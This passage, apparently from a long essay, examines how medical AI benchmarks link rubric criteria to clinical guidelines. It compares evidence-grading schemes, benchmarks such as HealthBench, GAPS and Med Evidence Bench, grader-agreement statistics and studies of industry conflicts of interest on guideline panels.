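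When a guideline makes a strong recommendation, the builder can check the certainty of the evidence behind it. If the certainty is low and none of the five situations applies, the builder can treat the recommendation as conditional.

### Grades that look alike

Many guidelines don't use GRADE. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, for example, give each recommendation a class for its strength and a level for its evidence. Class 1 means that clinicians should take the action described, 2a that doing so is reasonable, 2b that it may be reasonable, and 3 that it doesn't help or does harm. Level A requires high-quality evidence, generally from more than one randomised trial. Level B-R means moderate-quality evidence from randomised trials, B-NR evidence from non-randomised studies, C-LD limited data and C-EO expert opinion.

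The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, uses a single category to rate both the evidence for a recommendation and the panel's agreement with it. Category 1 means high-level evidence and the support of at least 85% of the panel. Category 2A requires the same support but only lower-level evidence. Category 2B means support from between 50% and 85% of the panel, and category 3 means major disagreement, whatever the level of evidence.

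| Scheme | Evidence label | Advice label | Firm advice on weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | High, moderate, low, very low | Strong, conditional | Only in special situations |
| American cardiology societies | A, B-R, B-NR, C-LD, C-EO | Class 1, 2a, 2b, 3 | Allowed, since any class can go with any level |
| NCCN | Part of the category | Category 1, 2A, 2B, 3 | Category 2A, if 85% of the panel agrees |

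The 2018 advice on calcium scores is class 2a, level B-NR, which is why the guideline describes a statin as "reasonable". Someone turning that advice into a criterion worth 8 points can easily leave that word out.

A builder who sorts NCCN advice by category still relies on the panel's judgment, because categories 2A and 2B differ only in how many panel members agreed. If most of the members consult for the same companies, their agreement may reflect those ties.

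The labels are also easy to confuse. A cardiology class 3 means "don't", while an NCCN category 3 means the experts disagree. A USPSTF grade of C means a small benefit, but in cardiology C means limited data or opinion. A provenance record should therefore name the scheme along with the grade, and a builder shouldn't convert between schemes by matching letters. Even Level A evidence may not count as high certainty, because GRADE assessors might lower its rating if several good trials disagree.

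Few guideline recommendations rest on top-level evidence, whatever the grading scheme. Fanaroff and colleagues (JAMA, 2019) found that 8.5% of 2,930 recommendations in 26 American cardiology guidelines had level A evidence, 50% had level B and 41.5% had level C. Among 3,399 European cardiology recommendations, 14.2% had level A. Poonacha and Go (2011) found that 6% of 1,023 recommendations in NCCN cancer guidelines were category 1 and 83% were category 2A.

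A rule that accepted only level A evidence would remove more than nine in ten American cardiology recommendations. Many of those recommendations are sound, including advice on emergencies and on questions so narrow that nobody is likely to run a trial. Evidence grades are more useful for deciding how firmly to word a criterion than whether to keep it.

### Linking rewards to evidence

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, apply this idea to AI training. They criticise HealthBench for relying on physicians' opinions, which they say could build regional habits and personal quirks into the scores. They propose linking each criterion to a guideline with a recorded version, and to the systematic reviews and GRADE ratings behind it. Better-supported criteria would then carry more weight in the scores. "Contextual override logic"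 would allow exceptions, and later results, such as patient outcomes, would feed back into the system.

Mutisya and colleagues are particularly concerned about low- and middle-income countries, where a guideline may assume drugs or scanners that a clinic doesn't have. A GRADE rating alone wouldn't solve this, because high-certainty evidence for a drug doesn't help patients who can't get it. The override is therefore an important part of the plan.

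The worry about personal quirks is less convincing for HealthBench Professional, since Kaul and Khurshid matched most of its clinical criteria to guidelines or similar documents. Linking criteria to guidelines would make that overlap easier to check, but it would not show whether the guidelines are sound. The plan calls for rigorously vetted guidelines, and source screening is one way to vet them.

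Evidence weights are easy to apply in software but may not mean much. The system in *Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) searches PubMed for studies relevant to a patient's case and draws recommendations from them. A language model gives each claim a quality score between 0 and 1, which the system multiplies by a fixed weight for the study's design.

| Study design | Weight |
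|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | 1.00 |
| Systematic review | 0.95 |
| Randomised trial | 0.90 |
| Cohort or other observational study | 0.70 |
| Case-control study | 0.60 |
| Design the system can't classify | 0.60 |
| Case series | 0.40 |
| Expert opinion | 0.25 |

These weights apply to one paper at a time, whereas GRADE assessors look at all the studies together. A meta-analysis of eleven small, flawed trials gets the full 1.00, though under GRADE its certainty could be low or very low. The observational evidence on infants' sleeping position gets 0.70 or less, regardless of the size of the effect. A paper whose design the system can't identify gets more weight than a known case series. The quality score may correct some of this, but the language model assigns it from the abstract, which may leave out serious flaws.

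The system also labels a recommendation "strong" if at least two randomised trials or meta-analyses support it. In GRADE terms, this confuses the strength of the evidence with the strength of the recommendation, because it ignores whether the benefit is worth the harm. A rubric builder who borrowed the weights would reward models for citing impressive kinds of study.

### GAPS and the lung cancer guideline

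*GAPS*, the benchmark whose paper criticized HealthBench for lacking a formal link to evidence, is designed to follow GRADE more closely. Its preview has 92 questions about non-small cell lung cancer and 1,691 rubric elements. A software agent wrote the elements from one NCCN guideline and related literature.

The agent turns each question into the form that systematic reviewers use (patients, treatment, comparison, outcome). It looks for evidence and widens the search if it finds too little. It writes a summary that notes how certain the evidence is and where it falls short. It then extracts the rubric elements from that summary. Positive elements are "must-have", "should-have" or "nice-to-have". Negative ones range from errors that don't affect the advice to dangerous errors, and a single dangerous error fails the answer.

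The problem with the agent's search order is that it treats a guideline panel's conclusion as the best evidence for itself. The agent looks for guidelines first, then systematic reviews, then randomised trials, then observational studies. *GAPS* calls this the GRADE evidence ladder, but GRADE has no such ladder. It rates a body of evidence for an outcome, and a panel considers that rating before making a recommendation. When sources disagree, the agent gives priority to the higher tier if the patients match, so a slanted recommendation could override the trial that contradicts it.

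The choice of literature has a similar effect. The collection contains the guideline and the papers found by following its citations back three steps. It excludes later papers that cite the guideline. This keeps the collection stable and easy to trace, but an inconvenient trial that the panel ignored will be missing unless another paper in the chain cites it. Two of the agent's three search tools cover only the guideline.

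The certainty ratings have little effect on the finished rubric, either. An element is "must-have" if the answer would be wrong without it, however weak the supporting evidence. The definitions also penalise recommending second-line treatment when first-line treatment is clearly indicated, and in this preview the order of treatments comes largely from the NCCN panel.

Little is known about the interests of the panel behind this edition. In a 2016 JAMA Oncology paper, Mitchell, Basch and Dusetzina looked up 125 authors of NCCN lung, breast, colon and prostate cancer guidelines in Open Payments and found that 108 (86%) had at least one financial tie to industry in 2014. General payments, such as consulting fees and meals, averaged about $10,000 per author, and research payments about $236,000. The NCCN says that it takes no industry money for developing guidelines, and it posts panel members'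 disclosures. The 2014 figures combine four panels and are too old to describe the current one, but they are reason enough to check its members for conflicts of interest. *GAPS* does not describe such a check.

The benchmark handles gaps in the evidence more carefully. Seven of its questions concern cases that the literature only partly covers, such as managing a lung nodule during pregnancy, and a good answer has to state the uncertainty. The best of the five models tested, GPT-5, averaged 0.72 on factual questions and 0.45 on these. Seven questions are too few for a firm conclusion, and the low scores may partly reflect the rubric, because when the evidence doesn't settle a case, the agent's "must-have" elements may be only one of several defensible answers.

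### Med Evidence Bench

The most detailed attempt to connect criteria with evidence comes from China. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Med Evidence Bench, which has 1,536 items and 6,411 criteria. The benchmark uses a fixed collection of about 40,000 documents, and each criterion that makes a medical claim links to the supporting passage in a particular version of a document.

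Fourteen clinicians took part. Specialists wrote the criteria, and a software agent compared each one with the collection and marked it as verified, lacking evidence or not applicable to the case. Other physicians reviewed the results, and the process repeated until they were satisfied. Besides citing a guideline, they had to confirm that the patient's age, condition, test method, units and country fitted the recommendation. This resembles GRADE's check for indirectness, and it would catch a criterion about a child that was based on advice for adults.

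Three fields in the record matter most for source screening: the type of source, the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation. Zhao and colleagues keep them separate and don't allow software to infer one from another. They also match a criterion's wording to the certainty of the evidence, with phrases that range from "suggestive of" to "diagnostic of". This works better than a weight or a "low certainty" label kept in a database, because the AI grader receives only the wording. A model in training can therefore learn caution from a criterion that requires it.

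Every physician who wrote, reviewed or settled the benchmark's criteria also declared any conflicts of interest involving the AI models, related products or organisations that develop guidelines. Anyone with a direct conflict took no part in the final decision on the criterion concerned. Few rubric projects describe a similar process.

The guideline panels were not asked the same questions. Tier A consists of current national and international evidence-based guidelines and regulators' safety documents, tier B of peer-reviewed consensus statements, and tier C of textbooks and hospital procedures. The tiers sort sources by type of document, and the selection process gives priority to tier A. A guideline written entirely by paid consultants could be in tier A as long as it was current and was presented as evidence-based. Zhao and colleagues say that GRADE and AGREE II informed the tiers but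 acknowledge that the tiers are not a validated grading system. They report no AGREE II scores for individual guidelines and describe no test of whether a panel was independent.

The certainty field has a related weakness, because it records the source's own rating. If a panel overrated the evidence for its preferred drug, the benchmark stores that rating. The collection holds guidelines, standards and textbooks, so the reviewers would have to go outside it to check the original trials.

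Errors in the sources could be costly because of how the benchmark scores answers. For each item *i*, let *P* be the points earned, *D* the points available and *E* the penalties for safety-critical errors. The score is

$$\text{ETS} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[E_i = 0]\,P_i}{\sum_i D_i}$$

The term in square brackets equals 1 if the answer contains no safety-critical errors and 0 if it contains any. On HealthBench, an answer that earned 15 of 20 points and then lost 6 for such an error would still score 9/20, but under this formula it would contribute nothing. Recommendations that conflict with key evidence count as safety-critical errors. If that evidence were a slanted guideline, a model that gave better advice than the guideline could lose all credit for the item.

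Some criteria also reward answers for naming a source, most often a Chinese guideline or consensus statement, although the prompts didn't ask for one. In the 365 scenarios built from real laboratory reports, the ten models averaged only 0.165 on criteria that required both the relevant rule and its source, compared with 0.366 on criteria for applying the rules. Zhao and colleagues reasonably say that a named source helps a doctor verify an answer, but they acknowledge that an answer citing equivalent international advice may have lost credit. A model trained on such criteria could learn to cite the expected authority, which an evidence check is meant to prevent.

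### Rewording a criterion

A builder can keep most of Med Evidence Bench's record and change where the certainty rating comes from. If a recent systematic review by people without relevant ties covers the question, its rating should replace the panel's. If there is no such review, the builder can ask a methodologist to assess the evidence. Commissioning a GRADE assessment for every line of a large dataset would cost too much, so the builder can limit this to the criteria that carry the most points and can mark the rest as rated by the panel.

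The next step is to match each criterion's wording to the strength of the recommendation behind it. The American *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* uses "clinicians should" for strong recommendations and "clinicians can consider" for conditional ones. A criterion about adrenaline for anaphylaxis should keep the firm wording, because a model that learned to hedge there would be dangerous.

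The invented rubric's line about statins needs softer wording if the builder accepts the low rating for acting on a calcium score. It gave 8 points to any answer that "advises him to discuss a statin with his doctor", even if the answer also told the man he certainly needed the drug. A version that fits the evidence would be "Presents a statin as an option to weigh with his doctor, without treating his calcium score as enough to decide."

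| What the answer tells the man | Original criterion | Reworded criterion |
|---|---|---|
| His score means he needs a statin, so he should ask his doctor to prescribe one | met | not met |
| A statin is worth discussing with his doctor, along with his blood pressure, smoking and own preferences | met | met |
| He feels well, so he can ignore the result | not met | not met |

The reworded line can keep its 8 points, though the builder might reduce them. If a randomised trial later shows that basing treatment on calcium scores prevents heart attacks, the builder can restore the firmer wording and record the trial.

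## The case against using guidelines as the standard

Rewording a criterion to fit its evidence still takes a guideline as the starting point. Kaul and Khurshid would start somewhere else, because guidelines give general advice for typical patients and take years to update. They object to these limits rather than to conflicts of interest, and the limits would remain even if no panel member had ever taken a fee. If they are right, a rubric builder who screens hundreds of guidelines for industry money may reduce bias but will still be using the wrong standard.

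Guidelines are meant to set generic professional standards. In American malpractice law, following a guideline can help clear a doctor, but departing from one doesn't in itself show negligence. A model trained to match guidelines may therefore learn to give answers that are easy to defend but not always best for the patient. Guideline decision trees also have to be simple enough for people to read and use, so they rarely cover a patient who skips pills or a symptom caused by an earlier prescription.

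Kaul and Khurshid want developers to use records of what treatments patients received and what happened to them afterwards. Developers would train models more on health records and insurance claims, and test whether the models can predict the results of randomised trials. Current benchmarks rarely use such evidence. In a published collection of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, they found 180 reusable benchmarks about treatment. Guidelines were the standard in 98 of these and human opinion in 58. Sixteen used outcomes from patient records, and none used randomised trials.

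### The prescribing cascade

The first example comes from a published case report. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet, an unsteady walk and trouble keeping up with her pills. She took diltiazem, which slows the heart and can cause swelling, and furosemide, which removes fluid. Furosemide had worsened her low potassium, for which she took another pill. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade, in which someone mistakes a drug's side effect for a disease and adds a second drug to treat it. A scan had also shown that her heart was pumping more weakly.

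Kaul and Khurshid put her case to OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians that cites guidelines and other medical literature.

| Medicine | Treating physician | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diltiazem | Replaced it with losartan | Did not advise stopping it |
| Furosemide | Lowered the dose | Raised the dose, for example to 80 mg a day |
| Metoprolol | Switched to a once-daily form | Mentioned that form, but not to reduce her pills |
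| Further drugs | None | Two more, and possibly a third |

The physician's plan worked, but this was a single patient and several of her drugs changed at once, so nobody knows how she would have done on the other plan. Guidelines also can't be blamed for everything that was missed. ChatGPT for Clinicians, which also cited guidance, advised stopping or tapering diltiazem because it can worsen heart failure in a weak heart, but it still missed the cascade and did not suggest reducing furosemide.

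Prescription records can reveal such cascades. *Magnitude of and Characteristics Associated With the Treatment of Calcium Channel Blocker–Induced Lower-Extremity Edema With Loop Diuretics* looked at people who started a dihydropyridine, a type of blood pressure drug related to diltiazem. After adjustment, about 1.9 times as many people began a diuretic like furosemide in the 180 days after starting the drug as in the 180 days before. For two other types of blood pressure drug, the ratio was only 1.12. *Amlodipine and frusemide* adds that diuretics may do little for swelling caused by dihydropyridines and can raise the risk of falls. A rubric builder could use these findings to support a criterion that rewards asking whether a medicine caused the swelling, even if no guideline mentions that question.

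### The drug-label question

The second example concerns drug labels, the long documents that the US Food and Drug Administration approves for each medicine. RxQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about medicines, relies on these labels. Software generates each question, and a language model then reads the label to confirm that the listed answer is right and to look for other options that might also be correct.

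Kaul and Khurshid wrote a question about a real 28-year-old woman who had been hospitalized nine times in a year with pancreatitis. She carried one altered copy of CFTR, the cystic fibrosis gene. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the pancreatitis resolved. The best answer was therefore that ivacaftor is "effective, with low certainty", but Google's Gemini certified "ineffective" on both checks. The drug's label did not list her variant or her condition, and the model treated an unapproved use as an ineffective one.

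That is a poor inference, because a label limits what the manufacturer may advertise and leaves out off-label use, which accounts for 30% to 80% of prescribing in some fields. When Kaul and Khurshid attached the case report, Gemini chose the right answer. It also correctly rejected ivacaftor for an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol, so it had not recommended the drug simply because the case report was attached.

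Pharmacists review RxQA's questions after the automated checks and might have caught this one. TreatmentPC, a similar benchmark, has no such review. The medical evidence is also thin. Jose (2026), in *Resolution of recurrent pancreatitis and nutritional recovery with CFTR modulator therapy*, describes a 19-year-old whose pancreatitis stopped on a drug combination that includes ivacaftor, but says the role of these drugs in such patients is not well defined. Petrocheilou, Kaditis and Loukou (2020), in *Pancreatitis in A Patient with Cystic Fibrosis Taking Ivacaftor*, report an adolescent who developed pancreatitis while taking ivacaftor, after it had partly restored the patient's pancreas. That patient had a different condition, but the contrast shows that a single case is weak evidence.

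Kaul and Khurshid admit that their examples are borderline, but reply that a counterexample needs published evidence that both the document and the model missed, so such cases are bound to be unusual. That is a fair reply, but the examples prove only that the method can fail, not how often it does.

Their third example involves the same 2018 calcium-score advice as the invented statin criterion. OpenEvidence cited that advice when recommending a statin to a 37-year-old man, though it applies only from age 40. The answer also ignored his result for apolipoprotein B, a blood test that many researchers consider a better guide to risk than the usual cholesterol figure and that is already a main measure in a 2021 Canadian guideline. Using a newer guideline and checking the patient's age would have fixed much of the problem, so this case supports better screening at least as much as abandoning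 guidelines.

Other researchers still build benchmarks around guidelines. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) defends the practice, arguing that guidelines keep care based on evidence and that one recommendation can affect many patients. The eight models it tested correctly detected 71% to 90% of the recommendations but gave the right guideline title for only 4% to 30%. A patient who gets guideline advice from a chatbot may therefore be unable to find out which panel wrote it. Zhao and colleagues found that the ten models they tested scored at least 0.975 on guideline knowledge but no more than 0.447 on cases built from real laboratory reports, which fits the complaint that knowing a guideline is a small part of treating someone.

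### Letting clinicians decide

Clinicians could set the standard instead of guidelines. A clinician noticed the prescribing cascade that three AI products missed, and clinicians can take account of missed pills, frailty and what a patient wants. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) treat clinical review as the ground truth for open-ended medical text. Clinicians read each answer against the source evidence and judge whether it is correct, complete and safe. Zheng and colleagues base their pass mark on physicians' own answers, which met about 10 of a case's 30 criteria. An answer that meets fewer than 10 gets no credit.

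Kaul and Khurshid agree that people should judge empathy, social norms and ethics, but they object to using clinicians as the standard for whether a treatment works. A doctor sees what happened after the treatment she chose, but not what would have happened with the alternative, so even long experience can mislead. Clinicians also may not offer an independent view if about 86% of the clinical criteria they write match an authoritative document.

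Physicians who write rubrics may also have industry ties, since most American physicians have received at least a small company payment. They are probably less attractive to companies than the leading specialists on guideline panels, and a large group of them will have varied interests. But one physician may write a criterion alone, and physicians with no ties can still repeat what they learned from an industry-sponsored panel.

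### Why agreement doesn't show accuracy

HealthBench tested its grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing the grader's verdicts with those of clinicians, who gave 60,896 yes-or-no labels on whether an answer met a criterion. Kaul and Khurshid calculate that 55,546 of these labels (91.2%) come from 27,773 examples that exactly two clinicians labelled. Two clinicians can't form a majority if they disagree, and even their agreement is a thin consensus.

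For 5,105 examples, the criterion was whether the answer was factually accurate. Two clinicians and GPT-4.1 labelled each one.

| GPT-4.1's verdict | Both clinicians said yes | Clinicians split | Both clinicians said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| No | 221 | 208 | 205 |

By these counts, GPT-4.1 matched an individual clinician's label 78.5% of the time, and the two clinicians matched each other 75.4% of the time. The grader seems as good as a doctor at matching clinicians' opinions, but nobody checked the answers against anything else. The table could look the same whether those opinions were mostly right or often wrong.

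If the shared verdict is right in the 3,380 examples where all three agree, and GPT-4.1 is wrong in all the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy is 66.2% and the clinicians' is about 88%. If GPT-4.1 is instead right every time, its accuracy is 100% and the clinicians' is 78.5%. The labels are the same in both scenarios, so the level of agreement is too.

Both scenarios also assume that a unanimous verdict is correct. If the two clinicians and the model had all learned the same slanted recommendation, they would agree and all be wrong. Measuring agreement cannot detect this error, which is the one that matters most for conflicts of interest.

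A high rate of agreement with clinicians can also hide rare dangers. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five of 100 notes are unsafe. A grader that passes every note agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time but catches none of the unsafe notes.

Removing a few erratic graders would not help much. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that clinicians disagreed on 22.5% of examples. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, so clearer questions would make the labels a little more consistent, but someone would still have to check whether the labels were true.

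### What outcomes can settle today

A treatment recommendation is harder to check than a risk prediction. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1.4 million patients. The records show who died or had complications, so anyone can compare the predictions with what happened. Checking a recommendation also requires knowing what would have happened without the treatment, which the records don't show.

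Treated and untreated patients often differ from the start, which confounds comparisons between them. Doctors give more furosemide to people with worse heart failure, so high doses may be associated with more deaths even if the drug helps. A model trained on these patients' records could learn to underdose those who need the drug most.

Early attempts to train on outcomes face this problem and must also choose which outcome to reward. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses past records to train a model that rates treatments. The reward is +100 if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies, and zero before then. Survival is hard for a sponsor to slant, but the reward leaves out disability and whether the patient wanted the treatment. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) combines a reward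 for predicting survival with one for matching guideline treatment for liver cancer, so the model could still earn points for following a slanted guideline.

Randomised trials largely avoid confounding, which is why Kaul and Khurshid want them for testing. *DeepImagine* (2026) already includes an experiment that trained a model on about 127,000 pairs of trial designs and results. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, built a test from 9,996 treatment comparisons in 7,207 trials. A model can do well on such a test by knowing how a disease usually behaves, so Koyun runs it twice, once with the treatment named and once with it hidden. The score, where MSE is the average squared error, is

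$$\text{interventional skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE with the treatment named}}{\text{MSE with the treatment hidden}}$$

Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.20 on comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes, meaning that its error fell by a fifth when it was given the treatment. A simpler model trained only on trial records scored −0.12, so its predictions were worse when it was given the treatment. The 0.20 is uncertain because Claude's training data may have included some of the results.

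Trials are also subject to industry influence. Companies don't post all their results, and they choose what to compare their drugs with. Only 2,327 of Koyun's comparisons (23%) were against another active treatment. Most of the rest were against placebo, and such comparisons are little help in choosing between two drugs for a patient.

How far a builder can rely on outcomes therefore depends on the criterion.

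| What the criterion rewards | Can outcomes check it today? |
|---|---|
| Stating that statins prevent some heart attacks in people at raised risk | Yes, in randomised trials |
| Recommending one drug over another | Only where a trial compared them |
| Asking whether a medicine caused the swelling | Partly, since records show the pattern but not whether asking helps |
| Starting a statin because of a calcium score | Weakly, from studies open to confounding |
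| Suggesting ivacaftor for a rare gene variant | No, there are too few patients |
| Asking about chest pain | Not from trial registries; it would take a study that followed patients after the conversation |
| Explaining a test result in plain words | No, but patients can say whether they understood |

Kaul and Khurshid concede that most medical record databases are not ready for large-scale AI training, and they expect a gradual shift over years. Until then, a builder can use trial results for the first two rows but will need guidelines or clinicians for most of the others, so those sources still need screening.

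Outcomes may be most useful for testing a model after rubric training. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which graders using a medical rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without the rubric rated its answers as less factually correct. A builder could keep some trial results out of the rubric and check whether the model predicts them better after training.

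## Whether conflicts change recommendations, and whether the checks find them

Screening guidelines takes a lot of work, which is worthwhile only if conflicts of interest change what panels recommend and the checks find the conflicts that matter. If panels with and without industry ties give the same advice, a rubric builder who rejects a guideline over its authors' consulting fees discards good criteria. Researchers have hardly tested whether the checks find the conflicts that matter.

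### What the pooled studies found

In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, a 2020 BMJ article based on a Cochrane review, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues collected 21 studies that compared documents written with and without conflicts of interest. The documents included guidelines, opinion pieces, literature reviews and reports of advisory committees, such as those that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on drug approvals. In the table, a relative risk above 1 means that documents with financial conflicts favoured a drug or device more often than those without.

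| Type of document | Studies pooled | Documents | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 4 | 86 | 1.26 (0.93–1.69) |
| Advisory committee reports | 4 | 629 | 1.20 (0.99–1.45) |
| Opinion pieces | 4 | 284 | 2.62 (0.91–7.55) |
| Literature reviews | 4 | 457 | 1.20 (0.97–1.49) |
| All four types | 13 | 1,456 | 1.26 (1.09–1.44) |

Guidelines with conflicts made favourable recommendations 26% more often, but the interval runs from 7% less often to 69% more often, so there may be no effect. Only the combined estimate excludes that possibility, and the original plan did not include the combined analysis.

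Roughly 53 in 100 guidelines with conflicts would make a favourable recommendation, compared with 42 in 100 without, a difference of about one guideline in nine. Even if bias explained the whole gap, a builder who discarded every guideline with conflicts would mostly lose advice that an independent panel would have given too.

Studies of individual votes are more informative. In three studies of advisory committees, covering 17,816 votes, members with financial conflicts voted for approval 14% more often than members without (interval 7% to 21%). Members of the same committee hear the same evidence, which removes some of the differences between the two groups. Still, committees may include more people with financial ties when they review a promising drug.

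The data give little support for two of the Institute of Medicine's rules, though they don't refute them. One rule keeps members with conflicts in a minority, but Nejstgaard and colleagues found no larger effect where at least half the authors had conflicts, though they had few documents for that comparison. The other rule requires a chair without conflicts, and none of the 21 studies reported whether a chair's conflicts matter more than an ordinary member's.

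Other researchers have interpreted the review in different ways. Murayama and Senoo cite it as evidence that guidelines with conflicts are more likely to favour drug companies. According to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, the influence of conflicts remains uncertain because the interval includes a reduction as well as an increase. The more cautious interpretation is right for guidelines alone. But the estimates for all four types of document are in the same direction, so financial ties are probably associated with favourable advice, whether or not they cause it.

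No newer pooled estimate seems to exist. Doherty and colleagues still relied on the 2020 review in August 2026. In *Disclosed and Undisclosed Conflicts of Interest in US Guidelines*, presented at a 2025 peer review congress, Bianconi, Fiore and colleagues called for research into whether such conflicts affect recommendations.

### Radiologists on breast screening panels

Interests that involve no company money may matter too. Norris, Burda and colleagues (2012), in *Author’s specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines*, examined 12 guidelines on mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 at average risk. Five of the guidelines had a radiologist among their authors, and all five recommended routine screening. Only three of the other seven did.

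The pattern is striking, but twelve guidelines are too few to prove much. Nejstgaard and colleagues put the relative risk at 2.10, with an interval from 0.92 to 4.77. Two other results were less likely to be due to chance. Primary care doctors made up 38% of the authors on panels that recommended routine screening and 90% on the other panels. Panels were also more likely to recommend it if their lead author had recently published more on diagnosing and treating breast disease, which could reflect an intellectual conflict or greater knowledge of the subject.

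Some specialists resent the suspicion that their income biases them. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, an article about a Canadian study of mammography, argues that many Canadian specialists already have long waiting lists and so wouldn't earn more from extra screening. It also criticises the chair of the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care for responding to experts' objections to a 2018 breast screening guideline by pointing to their income from imaging. The news report that quoted the chair mentioned no answer to the experts' arguments. That criticism is fair, because an expert with an interest can still be right. But a specialist with a full waiting list may still overrate a test for reasons other than extra income.

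### Bias, expertise or a better drug

Suppose a company sells a drug that works well and pays many specialists to lecture about it. Some of them join guideline panels, which recommend the drug because it works. Another company's drug fails its trials, so nobody lecturing for that company joins a panel and no panel recommends the drug. A study comparing the two drugs would link financial ties to favourable advice even if every panel member was impartial.

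Fifteen of the 21 studies in the 2020 review were open to this kind of error because they compared documents about different drugs or patient groups. Nejstgaard and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

Expertise is just as hard to separate from bias. Grover, a researcher who had studied 18 guidelines covering the ten top-selling drugs of 2016, said in Undark's *Policing Big Pharma's Influence Over Doctors' Treatment Guidelines* (2019) that it would be very hard to find experts on such drugs with no conflicts at all. If nearly everyone who knows a drug well has taken money from its maker, researchers have no similar group of independent experts to compare them with.

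*Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* (Coderre-Ball and Phillips, 2024) examined 56 research papers on a surgical implant for prolapse and incontinence. Of these, 53 had at least one American physician author with company payments. The other three were too few to show whether payments were associated with weaker research.

Payments can also result from guideline work. *Industry relationships among authors of U.S. Clinical Practice Guidelines in cardiology* points out that authors may gain status from a guideline and then receive speaking or consulting fees. A study that counts those later payments as conflicts may treat an effect of the guideline as an influence on its recommendations.

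Advice on childhood obesity shows how hard it is to tell whether conflicts changed a particular recommendation. In 2023, the American Academy of Pediatrics told doctors to offer weight-loss drugs to adolescents with obesity. More than a third of the contributors had undisclosed ties to makers of obesity drugs, according to a summary by HIFA, a health information forum, of a 2025 BMJ analysis by Laura Schmidt and colleagues. Eleven such companies also gave the academy an estimated $1.9 million to $2.6 million in sponsorship from 2012 to 2024. In 2024, the USPSTF recommended only intensive behavioural programmes. Money may explain the difference, but two impartial panels could have disagreed simply because the task force usually waits for long-term results, which the newer drugs didn't yet have in children.

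Other errors in the research probably make the effect look smaller than it is. Eleven of the 21 studies relied only on what the documents disclosed, so they may have counted some panels with undisclosed payments as free of conflicts. That would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

Two studies avoided some of these problems by each comparing a guideline with conflicts to one without. In both pairs, only the guideline with conflicts was favourable. One pair covered efalizumab, a psoriasis drug that its makers withdrew in 2009 after patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. But two pairs are weak evidence, because researchers may choose pairs that make a good story.

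### Authors who declared nothing

Hidden payments are easier to count than their effects. Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*, looked up American ophthalmology guideline authors in Open Payments. Bianconi and colleagues did the same for obesity guidelines. Yamamoto, Ozaki and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Conflicts of Interest Disclosure and Quality of Clinical Practice Guidelines*, compared declarations with company payment data in Japan. The table also includes the pelvic mesh study, which covers research paper authors and provides no direct evidence about guideline panels.

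| Study | People checked | Undeclared payments |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 149 physicians who declared no financial interests in ophthalmology guidelines | 81 (54%) had recorded payments |
| Bianconi and colleagues | 145 authors of five obesity guidelines | 33 (23%) had not disclosed payments from companies in the field |
| Yamamoto and colleagues | 1,114 contributors to 23 Japanese guidelines | 94 (8%) left out payments above the disclosure threshold |
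| Coderre-Ball and Phillips | 247 US physician authors of mesh research papers | 101 (about 40%) declared no conflict but had received more than $100 |

The percentages differ partly because the studies use different denominators. The ophthalmology figure covers only people who declared nothing. Limiting the mesh figure to the 182 authors who explicitly declared no conflict raises it to 55%, close to the ophthalmology figure. Judged by payment records alone, about half of the declarations of no conflict in each group were wrong.

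Many of these payments were small or may have been unrelated to the topic. Among mesh authors with undeclared payments, 54 had received between $100 and $1,000, while 11 had received more than $100,000. In obesity, Bianconi and colleagues found that two-thirds of the undisclosed totals were below $10,000. They suggest that complicated and inconsistent disclosure rules may explain some of the omissions.

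Every obesity guideline had a chair or first author who had received payments from companies in the field. Of the nine people in those roles who had received payments, seven had disclosed nothing, though each had received less than $10,000. A builder with time to look up only a few names should therefore start with the chair and first author, even if the guideline reports no conflicts for them.

Gastroenterology has similar problems. The medical news site MDedge reported on endoscopy guidelines that listed 91 people as authors a total of 581 times. They disclosed general payments in 119 of those listings, and more than three times as many listings had undisclosed payments in the register.

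Other panels disclose much more. *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence* reports one undeclared research payment above $10,000 among the 25 authors of the American Diabetes Association's 2021 standards of care. But only 15 of them were US-based physicians whom the researchers could look up in Open Payments. The register listed payments to 12 authors over three years, and self-declarations raised the number with financial conflicts to 13.

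### Do document scores match payment records?

Apparently no study has directly compared AGREE II editorial independence scores with payment records. Researchers have compared other parts of AGREE II with conflicts of interest, and the results give little reason to trust a high score.

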